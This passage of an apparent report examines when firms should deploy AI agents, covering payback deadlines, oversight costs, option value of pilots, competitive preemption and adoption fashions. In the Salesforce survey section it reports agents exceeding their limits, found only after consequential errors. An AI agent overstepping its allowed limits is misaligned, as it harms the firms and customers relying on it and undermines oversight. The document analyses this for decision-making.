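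The two periods measure slightly different things, since a satisfactory return can come well after a project has recovered its cost. The seven-to-twelve-month figure comes from a 2024 article by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, not from the executives. If the executives had strictly applied a one-year cutoff, they would have rejected nearly all of their typical AI projects, but 85% of their organisations had increased AI investment in the past year and 91% planned to increase it again. Many of these firms evidently exempt AI from their usual deadlines or have no deadlines.

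Agents take even longer to pay off. Among executives whose organisations already used agentic AI, 10% reported significant returns. Half expected returns within three years, and another third expected them to take three to five years.

Other executives have less time to show a return. ITPro's *‘AI is no longer about experiments. It is about results’* reports that all the senior UK and US leaders surveyed in 2025 by the software firm Emergn expected a return on AI within two years, and 77% expected new AI systems to produce value within twelve months. But 34% said their AI projects were taking longer than planned, often while boards pressed them to meet deadlines. And 57% said expectations were growing faster than their organisation's ability to deliver.

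Late projects with fixed deadlines are the most likely to lose testing time, as in the example of the agent that took six months to build. Emergn's results are consistent with this, but ITPro doesn't report whether any firm shortened its tests, and a project may be late because the firm is testing it thoroughly.

Salesforce's *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders* comes closer to measuring the trade-off between speed and oversight. In May 2026, Salesforce, which sells AI agents and the software that connects them to a company's data, surveyed people in 20 countries who influence decisions to buy agents. Most of the findings come from the roughly 600 respondents (30%) whose organisations had fully deployed agents. Organisations with heavier oversight, such as real-time monitoring, audit logs and rules for referring cases to a person, reported reaching a positive return in 9.3 months, compared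 with 7.2 months for those with lighter oversight. An eight-month payback deadline would therefore rule out the average project with heavier oversight but not the average one with lighter oversight.

Among organisations with below-average governance, 32% learned that an agent was exceeding its limits only after a consequential error, compared with 18% of those with above-average governance. Of respondents whose AI projects had slowed, stalled or failed, 38% said they would set up stronger governance and clearer ways to refer problems to people.

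For an agent that earns $100,000 a month, paying back 2.1 months later because of heavier governance leaves the firm roughly $210,000 behind. If that governance lowers the chance of discovering a problem through a consequential error by 14 percentage points, it is worth the delay when such an error costs more than about $1.5 million. A few mistaken refunds would cost far less, but losing an important database might cost that much or more.

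This calculation assumes that governance caused both differences, which the survey can't establish. Firms with more dangerous or complicated projects may choose heavier oversight and also take longer to see returns. In that case, governance would account for less than the full 2.1-month delay. These firms would also have had more consequential errors without oversight, so the calculation would understate the value of oversight.

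Salesforce's average of about eight months is much shorter than Deloitte's two to four years. Agents may have improved between the two surveys, and the buyers Salesforce surveyed may have counted from launch. Salesforce's average may also be biased towards fast projects, because many of the deployments were probably recent. Salesforce reports that agent deployments on its platform more than doubled in a year, and a firm that launched an agent six months ago can only report a return that came within those six months.

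Some preparation slowed firms down, but those that brought the relevant data together before deployment reached a meaningful return in 7.3 months, compared with 8.8 months for those that fixed their data afterwards. Salesforce sells products for this work and so benefits from the finding, but there is a plausible explanation for it. Better data makes an agent more useful from the start, which can help a project meet its deadline. An audit log helps less with the deadline because it is mostly useful when something goes wrong.

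### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to checking when management sets a productivity target and a deadline. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got merged into the company's software per month.

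The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The changes had become larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

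Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. Perhaps automated reviewers caught most of what people used to catch, or many human reviews had caught little. In either case, the company lost little by doing less human review, as the earlier formula for the value of review would imply.

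But reverts and quick fixes are crude measures of quality, because they don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to change in two years. He et al. interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other drawbacks. The company also had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other firms may do worse.

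It is unclear how much the deadline contributed. Output barely changed when the order came, then rose as individual developers started using AI and used it more. The extra volume could have overwhelmed reviewers even without a target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, which had no common output target. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. For contributors classed as operators of agent fleets, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before agents were in use. The 8-point gap also disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Some of the difference therefore reflects which contributors use agents, rather than an effect of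 agents on review.

The target affected what the company measured. A merged change counted the same whether a colleague had studied it for an hour or approved it without comment. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a person's approval.

### Projects that a short cutoff prevents

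A strict deadline can also keep immature agents out of use. Suppose an agent that handles insurance claims from start to finish costs $1.2 million and saves $50,000 a month. The agent would take two years to pay back, so a firm with a one-year cutoff would not build it. The same firm might approve a $60,000 tool that drafts letters for claims staff and saves $10,000 a month, because it would pay back in six months. The drafting tool is also safer, since a person reads each letter before it goes out.

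Some evidence suggests that firms are choosing this kind of work. Deloitte found that organisations were concentrating on AI projects in which they had high confidence, and buyers in Salesforce's survey named a tightly limited task as one of the two main reasons their most autonomous agents succeeded. Earnings pressure can have the same effect. In a survey by Graham and colleagues, 55% of executives said they would delay a new project. They might well delay an agent too, and would have more reason to if its mistakes would be expensive to reverse.

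The projects that pay back fastest are not always the safest. Suppose an agent costs $600,000. Without human reviewers, it saves $100,000 a month and pays back in six months. With them, it saves $60,000 a month and pays back in ten. A firm with an eight-month cutoff can approve only the version without reviewers. If company policy requires reviewers, the cutoff stops the project, but if the manager proposing it decides how much checking to include, the cutoff gives that manager a reason to remove them. A firm that wants to keep its cutoff should therefore set the required testing and supervision before calculating the payback period.

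## Deploying now, running a pilot or waiting

A payback calculation compares accepting a project today with rejecting it, but a firm can often postpone the decision. An agent that barely pays for itself this year may do much better next year with a better model, or may turn out to be useless. Being able to wait and choose later has an option value, which the firm gives up when it deploys.

### Why a positive net present value is not enough

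*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building the factory today has a net present value of $300, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386.

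Waiting costs the firm $100 in lost sales. But the firm gains $72.70 by delaying the $800 payment by a year, and avoids an average loss of $113.60 from owning a factory when widgets sell for $50. The net gain is the $86 difference.

Waiting loses its advantage if the firm can get its money back. If it could resell the factory for the full $800 when the price fell, building today would be worth about $414. The firm should also build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales lost by waiting would then matter more than the risk. If the firm can't wait, perhaps because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, the ordinary net present value rule applies.

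How much should benefits exceed costs before a firm commits? McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the simplest version of their model, the cost is fixed and the value of the benefits moves up and down at random, with no expected growth. The firm should invest when the ratio of benefits to cost reaches

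$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}, \quad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\varepsilon(\varepsilon - 1) = r \text{ and } \varepsilon > 1$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in value. The required ratio is 2 if $\sigma$ is 20% and $r$ is 4%, and about 2.9 if $\sigma$ is 50% and $r$ is 10%. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory further in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

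The bar for deploying an agent depends on how much the firm could recover if it changed its mind. The firm can cancel a subscription, but most of the set-up cost is sunk. Pindyck counts the costs of hiring, training and firing workers as partly irreversible too, so a firm that dismisses its refund clerks has committed more than the cost of the software.

A strict payback cutoff also rejects projects with a modestly positive net present value, so it can serve as a very rough allowance for option value. It is rough because it sets the same deadline for a subscription the firm can cancel next month as for a redesign it can't undo.

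### Three choices in one model

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and adds a pilot as a third choice. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any firm's returns. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software, and may hold investments that the subject affects.

The model has two periods. In each period, the firm's earnings from an agent equal the firm's capability $k$ times the AI's capability. The firm's capability includes clean data, trained staff and knowledge of which cases need a person. The AI's capability, which includes reliability and cost, is $m_0$ in the first period and an uncertain amount $M$, with mean $\mu$, in the second. Full deployment costs $I$, which the firm can't recover, and the firm discounts second-period earnings by a factor of $\delta$.

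If the firm deploys now, it earns money in both periods and its own capability rises by $d$. But its installed system captures only a share $\rho$ of the later progress in AI. With a constant for the importance of the task set to 1, deploying is worth

$$D = k m_0 - I + \delta(k + d)\left[m_0 + \rho(\mu - m_0)\right]$$

A firm that waits earns nothing in the first period. It then sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that is profitable:

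$$W = \delta\, E\left[\max(kM - I,\ 0)\right]$$

A pilot costs $p$ and raises the firm's capability by $\ell$, and the firm then has the same choice:

$$P = -p + \delta\, E\left[\max((k + \ell)M - I,\ 0)\right]$$

In Tewari's baseline, $k$ is 0.8, $m_0$ is 1, $I$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.95. The pilot costs 0.12 and adds 0.4 to the firm's capability, while full deployment adds 0.2. Suppose AI capability will average 1.8 in the second period and the installed system captures 20% of the progress. A firm that deploys now pays 2 and earns 0.8 in the first period. It earns $1.0 \times 1.16$ in the second period, which is worth 1.102 today, so it loses 0.098 overall.

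| Expected future capability | Share captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

If full deployment costs $1.2 million, each unit in the table is worth $600,000. In the first row, deploying now loses about $59,000, while the pilot is worth about $70,000 and waiting is worth about $8,000.

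When expected future capability is 1.8, deploying becomes profitable once the system captures about 33% of later progress, but deploying beats running the pilot only above 48%. Between those figures, deployment has a positive net present value, but the firm should still hold off.

A firm can raise the share it captures by making the model easy to replace, for example by keeping its data, tests and business rules separate from any vendor's product. In the $1.2 million example, a firm that raised its share from 20% to 80% would gain about $145,000 more than it would from the pilot, so it should pay no more than that for the flexibility. Tewari treats the flexibility as free and doesn't estimate the share for any real system. The share is probably high for an agent that can switch models through a setting, and lower if the firm must repeat months of testing after each switch.

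### What the pilot has to teach

The pilot is a good option in this example because it makes later deployment much more likely to be profitable. With an expected capability of 1.8, Tewari's formula implies a firm that only waits has about a 5% chance of finding deployment profitable. After a pilot, the chance is about 57%. The pilot could cost almost twice as much and still be better than waiting.

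This result depends heavily on the baseline assumption that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment. That seems generous to pilots, and Tewari acknowledges that full deployment may teach more because it involves real working conditions. If both added 0.4 to the firm's capability, deploying now would be worth 0.122 in the first row of the table, slightly more than the pilot. If the pilot added 0.2 and deployment 0.4, the pilot would lose money.

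If a pilot only produces a polished demonstration built around one model's quirks, it may be useless when the firm changes models. Tewari recommends using pilots to learn things that will still matter, such as whether the firm can get reliable data, which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure the quality of the results. For an agent that pays refunds, a benchmark built from past cases would be useful with any later model.

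Tewari also assumes that a firm is certain to learn from a pilot, but a real pilot can miss rare, expensive errors and leave the firm overconfident.

### How a cost of delay can justify deploying at a loss

Tewari accounts for competition by subtracting a cost of delay from the values of waiting and piloting. In the first row of the table, deploying now is the best option only if the delay from piloting costs more than 0.215 (0.117 + 0.098) and the delay from waiting costs more than 0.112 (0.014 + 0.098). In the $1.2 million example, these thresholds are about $129,000 and $67,000, or 11% and 6% of the cost of deployment.

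The agent is no better than before, and the firm still loses $59,000 by deploying it. It deploys because delay would cost it more.

For this result to hold, delay must take away something the firm already has, such as customers who would leave for a competitor. If delay only meant missing future profits from AI, a firm that never deployed would break even, which is better than losing $59,000. Whether rivals take existing business from firms that wait depends on the market.

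A pilot may also reduce the loss from delay. Suppose a firm would lose 0.15 by waiting, because important customers would conclude it had no plans for AI, but only 0.05 if it could show them a pilot. The pilot would be worth 0.067 after that loss, compared with −0.136 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying now. The firm should run the pilot, even though competition has made waiting the worst choice.

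### Why faster progress can be a reason to delay

Faster expected AI progress can strengthen the case for running a pilot over deploying immediately. In Tewari's example, raising expected future capability from 1.8 to 2.4 makes immediate deployment profitable for a firm that captures 20% of the progress, with the value of deployment rising from −0.098 to 0.016. But the value of the pilot rises more, from 0.117 to 0.726, so the cost of delay needed to justify deploying immediately more than triples, from 0.215 to 0.710.

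The firm that deploys now gets only a fifth of the extra progress. The firm that runs a pilot gets all of it if it later deploys, and has more capability of its own to use it with. In general, faster progress favours the pilot over immediate deployment when

$$(k + \ell) \times \Pr(\text{later deployment pays}) > \rho(k + d)$$

Higher expected progress can make immediate deployment either easier or harder to justify. In the baseline, when expected capability is 1.4, immediate deployment is the best choice only if the system captures at least 66% of progress. That requirement falls to 48% at 1.8, because there is more progress to capture, and rises to 73% at 2.4, because the pilot has become so valuable.

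Greater uncertainty also favours delay, even if average progress stays the same. A firm that has waited or run a pilot can take advantage of an unexpectedly good model and decline to deploy after an unexpectedly poor one, whereas a firm that has already deployed gets the average of both outcomes.

These results leave out the damage an immature agent can do. In Tewari's model, a poor agent earns less than a good one but never loses money, so a firm that has deployed an agent never has a reason to switch it off. Including harmful errors in the model would make early deployment less attractive, unless firms can only discover those errors by using the agent.

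### Learning from agents in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that possibility for a regulator choosing how widely society should use AI. The same arithmetic also works for a firm choosing how much of its work to give an agent.

Suppose an agent would bring in $100,000 a year for two years, but there is a 27% chance that it has a hidden fault that does $400,000 of damage a year. The expected damage is $108,000 a year, more than the agent would bring in, so a firm with no way to learn whether the agent has the fault would not deploy it.

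Now suppose that a year of full use would certainly reveal any fault, and that the firm could then withdraw the agent. The firm expects to lose $8,000 in the first year. In the second, it has a 73% chance of earning $100,000 from an agent it knows to be safe, and that chance is worth about $69,000 today. Deploying is therefore worth about $61,000, mostly because of what the firm learns in the first year.

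More generally, if $b$ is the yearly benefit and $h$ the yearly damage from a faulty agent, full deployment is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is below

$$\frac{(1 + \delta)b}{h + \delta b}$$

In this example, with $\delta$ again at 0.95, that limit is 39%, compared with 25% for a firm that can't learn. (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.)

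If the firm can't withdraw the agent, it should start smaller. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a fault equals the share of work the agent does. With a 27% chance of a fault, the firm should give the agent about 45% of the work in the first year, and the whole project is worth only about $8,000. With a 20% chance, the agent should get about 68% of the work. At that risk, the firm would deploy the agent fully if it could learn nothing.

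Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which tests outside live use reveal faults at a fixed rate, regardless of how many people use the AI. The table shows how the chance to learn changes first-year deployment compared with no learning.

| Where faults come to light | Deployment is reversible | Deployment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| In live use | More deployment | Less if the firm expects a net benefit, and possibly more if it expects a net loss |
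| In tests outside live use | No change | Less if the firm expects a net benefit, and no change if it expects a net loss |

Gans expects offline tests to work best where conditions stay the same in live use, and to be less informative where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A firm can test offline whether a refund agent reads an order correctly, but it is harder to predict what customers will try once they discover that an agent approves refunds.

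A firm can learn from an agent's failures in live use only if someone notices them. If the firm in the example had only a 50% chance of noticing a fault during the first year, deployment would be worth about $23,000 instead of $61,000. If the chance were below about 20%, deployment would not be worthwhile. Most of the failed runs that Li and colleagues studied ended like successful ones, so a firm without good monitoring can't count on learning much from failures. A firm also needs to be able to withdraw the agent, which some of the builders in Monte Carlo's survey could not do quickly.

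The value of a trial also depends on how many firms learn from it. Suppose the chance of a fault is 45%. A single firm would lose about $28,000 on average by deploying the agent to find out whether it has the fault. But if three similar firms could all learn from one firm's trial, they would together gain about $77,000. Each would prefer that another firm went first, and the firm that did would need some reward for sharing its results. Without that reward, all three may wait, or several may separately pay to discover the same fault.

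Waiting is no more informative if nobody uses the time to investigate. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, makes this point about proposals to pause AI development. The point applies equally to a firm that postpones an agent for six months without testing it.

### When other people bear the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion, mainly because they make different assumptions. In their model, society learns about harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. They therefore conclude that society should adopt it gradually, starting where it would do the least damage.

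In their illustration, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it by then would be unable to stop. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. These timescales are much too long to guide a decision about office agents, but they show how strongly the risk of irreversible harm can favour waiting.

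Here, faster progress leads to delay for a different reason than in Tewari's model. More capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when the technology will keep improving for decades. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to cases where the damage is large.

Firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the slower growth rate applies and the yearly damage in one industry would be four times its output. Society would want that industry to wait about 40 years, but a firm that bore half the damage would adopt after about 29. The wrong industries may also adopt first, since a technology can be profitable for its users and very harmful to everyone else.

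Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous industries. They also acknowledge that early use might help people learn, which they suggest could justify experiments in a few industries. That would bring them closer to Gans. For agents, learning before release and learning from live use both seem important. A firm can find many faults by testing an agent on old records and simulated customers, and should do so first because those tests harm nobody. To find the faults that appear only in live use, it can start with work it can easily reverse and customers it can compensate.

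### Whether firms actually wait

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about AI makes firms hold back. Tewari cites a 2026 working paper by Priyank Gandhi and others, *Awaiting the prompt?*, which found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The paper attributes this to firms' option to wait while the costs and benefits were still unclear.

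Higher borrowing costs could also have reduced investment a little, even if no manager deliberately chose to wait. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found that the more exposed firms faced higher borrowing costs after ChatGPT's release. The difference was nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, or about $80,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

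Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty from newspaper coverage of AI and found that increases in it tend to reduce activity across the economy. Neither this result nor the fall in investment shows what firms did with agents, since a firm could cut spending on buildings and equipment while deploying an agent too early.

Forrester found many firms still running pilots. They may be following something like Tewari's advice, or they may be unable to decide. As Tewari points out, the number of pilots doesn't show which. It would be more informative to know whether a firm had set conditions in advance for deploying or dropping the agent.

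## Pressure from rivals, boards and fashion among adopting firms

A firm that would do better to keep an agent in a pilot may deploy it because other firms have deployed theirs. Its managers may fear that a rival will take its customers. They may also treat other firms' decisions as evidence that agents work, or want the firm to look up to date whether or not the agent works well. Learning that a rival's agent performs badly should reassure managers who fear losing customers, but it may do little to reassure those who want the firm to look up to date.

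### Taking customers before a rival does

Preemption means acting early to take something that a rival can't win back. Suppose two similar shops can each deploy a customer-service agent now or in two years. Deploying now would lose a shop $200,000, while deploying later would earn it $300,000. But if only one shop deploys now, it also permanently takes customers worth $700,000 from the other.

| | Shop waits | Shop deploys now |
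|---|---|---|
| Rival waits | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Rival deploys now | −$400,000 | −$200,000 |

The shop is $200,000 better off deploying now, whatever its rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both deploy an agent that loses money, although each would have been $500,000 better off if both had waited. If the customers were worth less than $500,000, each shop would do better to wait, whatever the other did.

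Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed firms that can adopt at any date and respond to each other. If adopting first is more profitable than adopting second, each firm tries to adopt slightly before the other, until the cost of adopting too soon cancels the advantage. With two firms, the leader therefore ends up no better off than the follower, though this result does not hold in general for larger groups. If the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt late without either having a reason to adopt earlier.

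The cost of adopting early matters as much as the potential gain. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), an early adopter can profit at its rival's expense, but a firm that takes longer to adopt may pay less to buy the technology and adjust to it.

### When any rival can buy the same agent

A rival can usually buy the same agent, or one much like it, so owning the agent gives a firm only a short lead. Suppose the customers who switch to the first firm are worth $40,000 a month, and the rival needs six months to install its own agent. If the customers then go back, deploying first is worth $240,000, which is too little to justify deploying the immature agent in the example. If they have signed three-year contracts, deploying first could be worth up to $1.44 million, and both firms would rush to deploy.

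Preemption is therefore more plausible for a bank or a supplier of business software, whose customers find it hard to switch, than for an online shop. It also requires the agent to attract customers. An agent that only cuts the cost of processing invoices gives customers no reason to switch unless the firm passes the saving on to them.

The prospect of collecting data that latecomers can't get is a weaker reason to adopt early than managers sometimes suggest. A refund agent can learn most of what it needs from cases that human clerks already handle, and a firm can record those without deploying the agent. Live use also reveals how customers behave towards an agent, but a rival can start collecting the same information as soon as it deploys its own. If both firms use the same vendor, and it uses every client's failures to improve its product, the rival also benefits from the early adopter's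 mistakes.

*Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) argues that listed companies cannot avoid adopting AI, because once some firms use it to cut costs, directors' duty to run a company efficiently obliges the others to follow. The argument is about where competition leads and is not evidence about when any firm should deploy an agent. It also assumes that agents cut costs. A rival whose agent makes expensive mistakes will struggle to undercut anyone for long, unless other people pay for the mistakes.

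### Copying other firms' decisions

If several similar firms have adopted agents, even a firm with nothing to fear from its rivals may infer that they know something it doesn't. This can lead to an information cascade, in which people who have observed others' choices all choose the same thing, whatever their private information suggests (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*).

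Suppose AI agents are equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each firm investigates privately and reaches the right answer 60% of the time. The firms decide in turn, and each sees what earlier firms chose but not what they found. If a firm's evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own finding.

A favourable finding multiplies the odds that agents are worthwhile by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. If the first two firms adopt, the third can infer that both had favourable findings, so the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If its own finding is unfavourable, the odds drop to 1.5 to 1, which is still a probability of 60%. The third firm should therefore adopt despite its own finding. Because it would have adopted whatever it found, the fourth firm learns nothing from its decision. The fourth firm is then in the same position as the third, so it adopts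 too, as does every later firm.

If agents are not worth adopting, the first two firms will both be wrong with probability 0.16 ($0.4^2$), and everyone will follow them. They will both be right with probability 0.36. Otherwise they split, their choices cancel out, and the next two firms start again. The chance of eventually getting a cascade towards the wrong choice is about 31% (0.16/0.52).

Copying is sensible for each firm, because a firm that relied only on its own finding would be wrong 40% of the time. But the group does badly, because the cascade leaves all the later findings unused. If 101 firms pooled their findings and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

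Early adopters' findings may also be less independent than the example assumes. If the first two firms both relied on the same vendor's demonstration, the chance that both were wrong would be 40%, not 16%, and the third firm would give their agreement far too much weight.

A cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. In this example, a firm should trust its own trial over the crowd if the trial is right more than 69% of the time. Publishing results would help even more, since one reliable report of how often an agent fails could outweigh any number of announcements. Better private evidence usually helps too. If each finding were right 70% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade would drop to about 16%. But Pastine and Pastine showed that greater accuracy does not always make wrong cascades less likely.

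The model fits agents fairly well in that firms announce adopting an agent much more readily than they disclose its error rate. It fits less well where managers change jobs, talk to each other or share a consultant, because they learn about results as well as decisions. People in laboratory experiments also follow the crowd less often than the theory predicts, which gives a mistaken cascade more chances to end.

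### Rewards for looking up to date

Neill distinguishes informational cascades from reputational ones. In an informational cascade, people copy others to find the correct choice. A manager concerned with reputation may copy a choice that looks wrong, because other people will approve of it.

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson (1996) describes management fashions as passing collective beliefs that fashion setters spread. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) tested what firms gain from following these fashions. For 100 of the largest American industrial companies, they counted press articles that linked each company to quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment. They also identified 36 companies that had made serious efforts to introduce total quality management, a system for reducing defects throughout a business.

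Neither press coverage nor implementation of these techniques improved financial performance over the following three to five years. But companies linked to them rose in *Fortune*'s survey of corporate reputation, and executives and analysts rated them as more innovative and better managed. Companies that had implemented total quality management gained about 0.35 points in reputation between 1991 and 1995, on a scale where the average was 6.7. Press coverage linking a company to a technique raised its reputation beyond the effect of implementation. Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose, but their long-term pay, such as share options, did not.

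Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, found a similar pattern in technology, but with better results for the firms. Wang followed 109 companies from the *Fortune* 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 and eight technologies that had been fashionable, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management software. Wang measured how often the press mentioned a company alongside a technology that was gaining popularity and how much the company budgeted for that technology.

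| | Linked to the technology in the press | Invested in the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation the next year | Up 0.52% for each 1% more mentions | Up 0.66 points for each $1 million |
| Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year | Up 0.27% for each 1% more mentions | Up about $45,000 for each $1 million |
| Financial performance | No difference | Worse the next year, better by the third year |

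Companies gained reputation from mentions even when they had not invested in the technology. The chief executive's gain did not depend on how the company performed. At that rate, an executive who approved a $1.2 million agent would earn about $54,000 more the next year, even if the agent lost the firm money.

These figures are associations, and some are hard to believe as causal effects. At 0.66 points per $1 million, a company could climb from 1 to 10 on the reputation scale for less than $14 million. The association may arise because well-run companies both attract praise and invest early. The sample also includes only companies prominent enough to appear in *Fortune*'s survey of the most admired firms, and smaller ones may get less credit for following a fashion.

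Wang found that companies gained no reputation from adopting a technology after its popularity in the press had peaked. An executive who wants the credit therefore has to adopt it while its popularity is still rising, which is also when it is least mature. An executive who waits two years for a better agent might raise the firm's profits but forfeit their own reward.

Wang, however, thinks technology fashions are not entirely hype. Companies often abandoned management techniques once they went out of fashion, but most of the eight technologies became part of ordinary work. Executives who followed the fashion seem to have been paid early for decisions that often turned out reasonably well.

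### Talking about AI without using it

If firms are praised just for being associated with a fashionable technology, they can get that praise without deploying anything. Li (2025) compared what managers at 721 American public companies outside the technology sector said about AI in earnings calls with how many AI-related jobs appeared on their employees' résumés (*AI Washing*). Talking more about AI did not predict more AI staff, even two years later.

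Talking about AI raised share prices in the days around the earnings announcement, while having more AI staff did not. Over the next 180 trading days the pattern reversed, and investors penalised companies that talked about AI without having the staff to support it. Managers whose pay depended more on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without hiring more AI staff.

Staff numbers are an imperfect measure of AI use, because a company that buys an agent may not need to hire anyone. Li partly allowed for this by counting only talk about AI that companies were developing in-house. The results suggest that some pressure from investors leads firms to issue press releases instead of deploying immature agents. This is better for customers, but other firms may wrongly take the announcements as evidence that agents are working. In the cascade example, an announcement by a firm that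 hadn't adopted an agent would count as much as a real adoption.

Investors may also reward some firms for copying their rivals. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that firms that followed their competitors in building AI skills attracted about $630,000 more in capital investment if they could also absorb outside knowledge.

### The case of enterprise software

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, one of Wang's eight technologies, offer a historical comparison. They connect a company's orders, stock, production, accounts and staff records, so that a sale can automatically change the production plan and generate an invoice. Like agents, they were fashionable and available to any large firm, but worked well only if the firm redesigned its procedures.

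Hitt, Wu and Zhou's *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (2002) used sales records from SAP, the largest supplier, to identify about 350 listed American companies that installed its system between 1986 and 1998. A typical installation cost about $15 million and took 21 months, and benefits began after an average of 31 months.

Adopters were between 1.7% and 4.2% more productive than other firms, depending on the method. Stronger firms may have been more likely to adopt, so Hitt and colleagues also compared adopters with themselves over time. Productivity, measured by value added, rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% once the system was complete, leaving it about where it began. The estimates are imprecise. Sales per employee kept rising after completion, but several other measures fell, perhaps because maintenance was expensive or the new systems made firms less flexible.

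The records ended too soon to show whether productivity later recovered. Investors apparently expected it to, because adopters' market value was about 8% higher on completion than before they started, after adjusting for their assets and market-wide movements. Wang found that performance improved by the third year, which also suggests a recovery, although that result combines ERP with seven other technologies. Investors seem similarly confident in AI, since Yu and colleagues found that technology companies that had adopted it more deeply tended to have higher market values relative to their assets.

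On average, then, firms that joined the ERP wave probably did not make a mistake, but some did badly. Hershey finished its system three months late, and its officials partly blamed the delay for earnings that fell 10% short of expectations. FoxMeyer, which had $7 billion in sales and had planned to spend $65 million on SAP's system, went bankrupt and claimed in court that the system was one of the reasons. Hitt and colleagues do not report whether either company had cut its testing, and Hershey's launch was late, so neither case proves that haste was to blame.

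The evidence on haste is more general. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, considers it fairly well established that rapid launches of such systems across a whole company at once are especially prone to disaster. Yet Cisco, the networking equipment maker, succeeded with this kind of launch. Fichman attributes its success to an unusual combination of circumstances, which another firm could easily miss if it copied only the speed.

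Hitt and colleagues expected ERP adopters to gain an advantage partly because installation was so difficult that other firms could not easily match it. Rivals could buy the same software, but not the redesigned procedures. A firm worried that rivals will preempt it with agents might therefore gain more from starting to redesign its procedures early than from giving customers an immature agent.

### Telling firms what their rivals are doing

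Firms that adopt AI at the same time may be copying each other or responding to the same new model. Two recent experiments distinguished between these explanations by telling randomly chosen firms how many of their rivals had adopted AI.

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran the larger experiment (*Innovation without borders*) in late 2025, as part of a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. It covered 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. The researchers asked each firm to estimate how many similar firms had invested in AI, then gave half the firms the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy.

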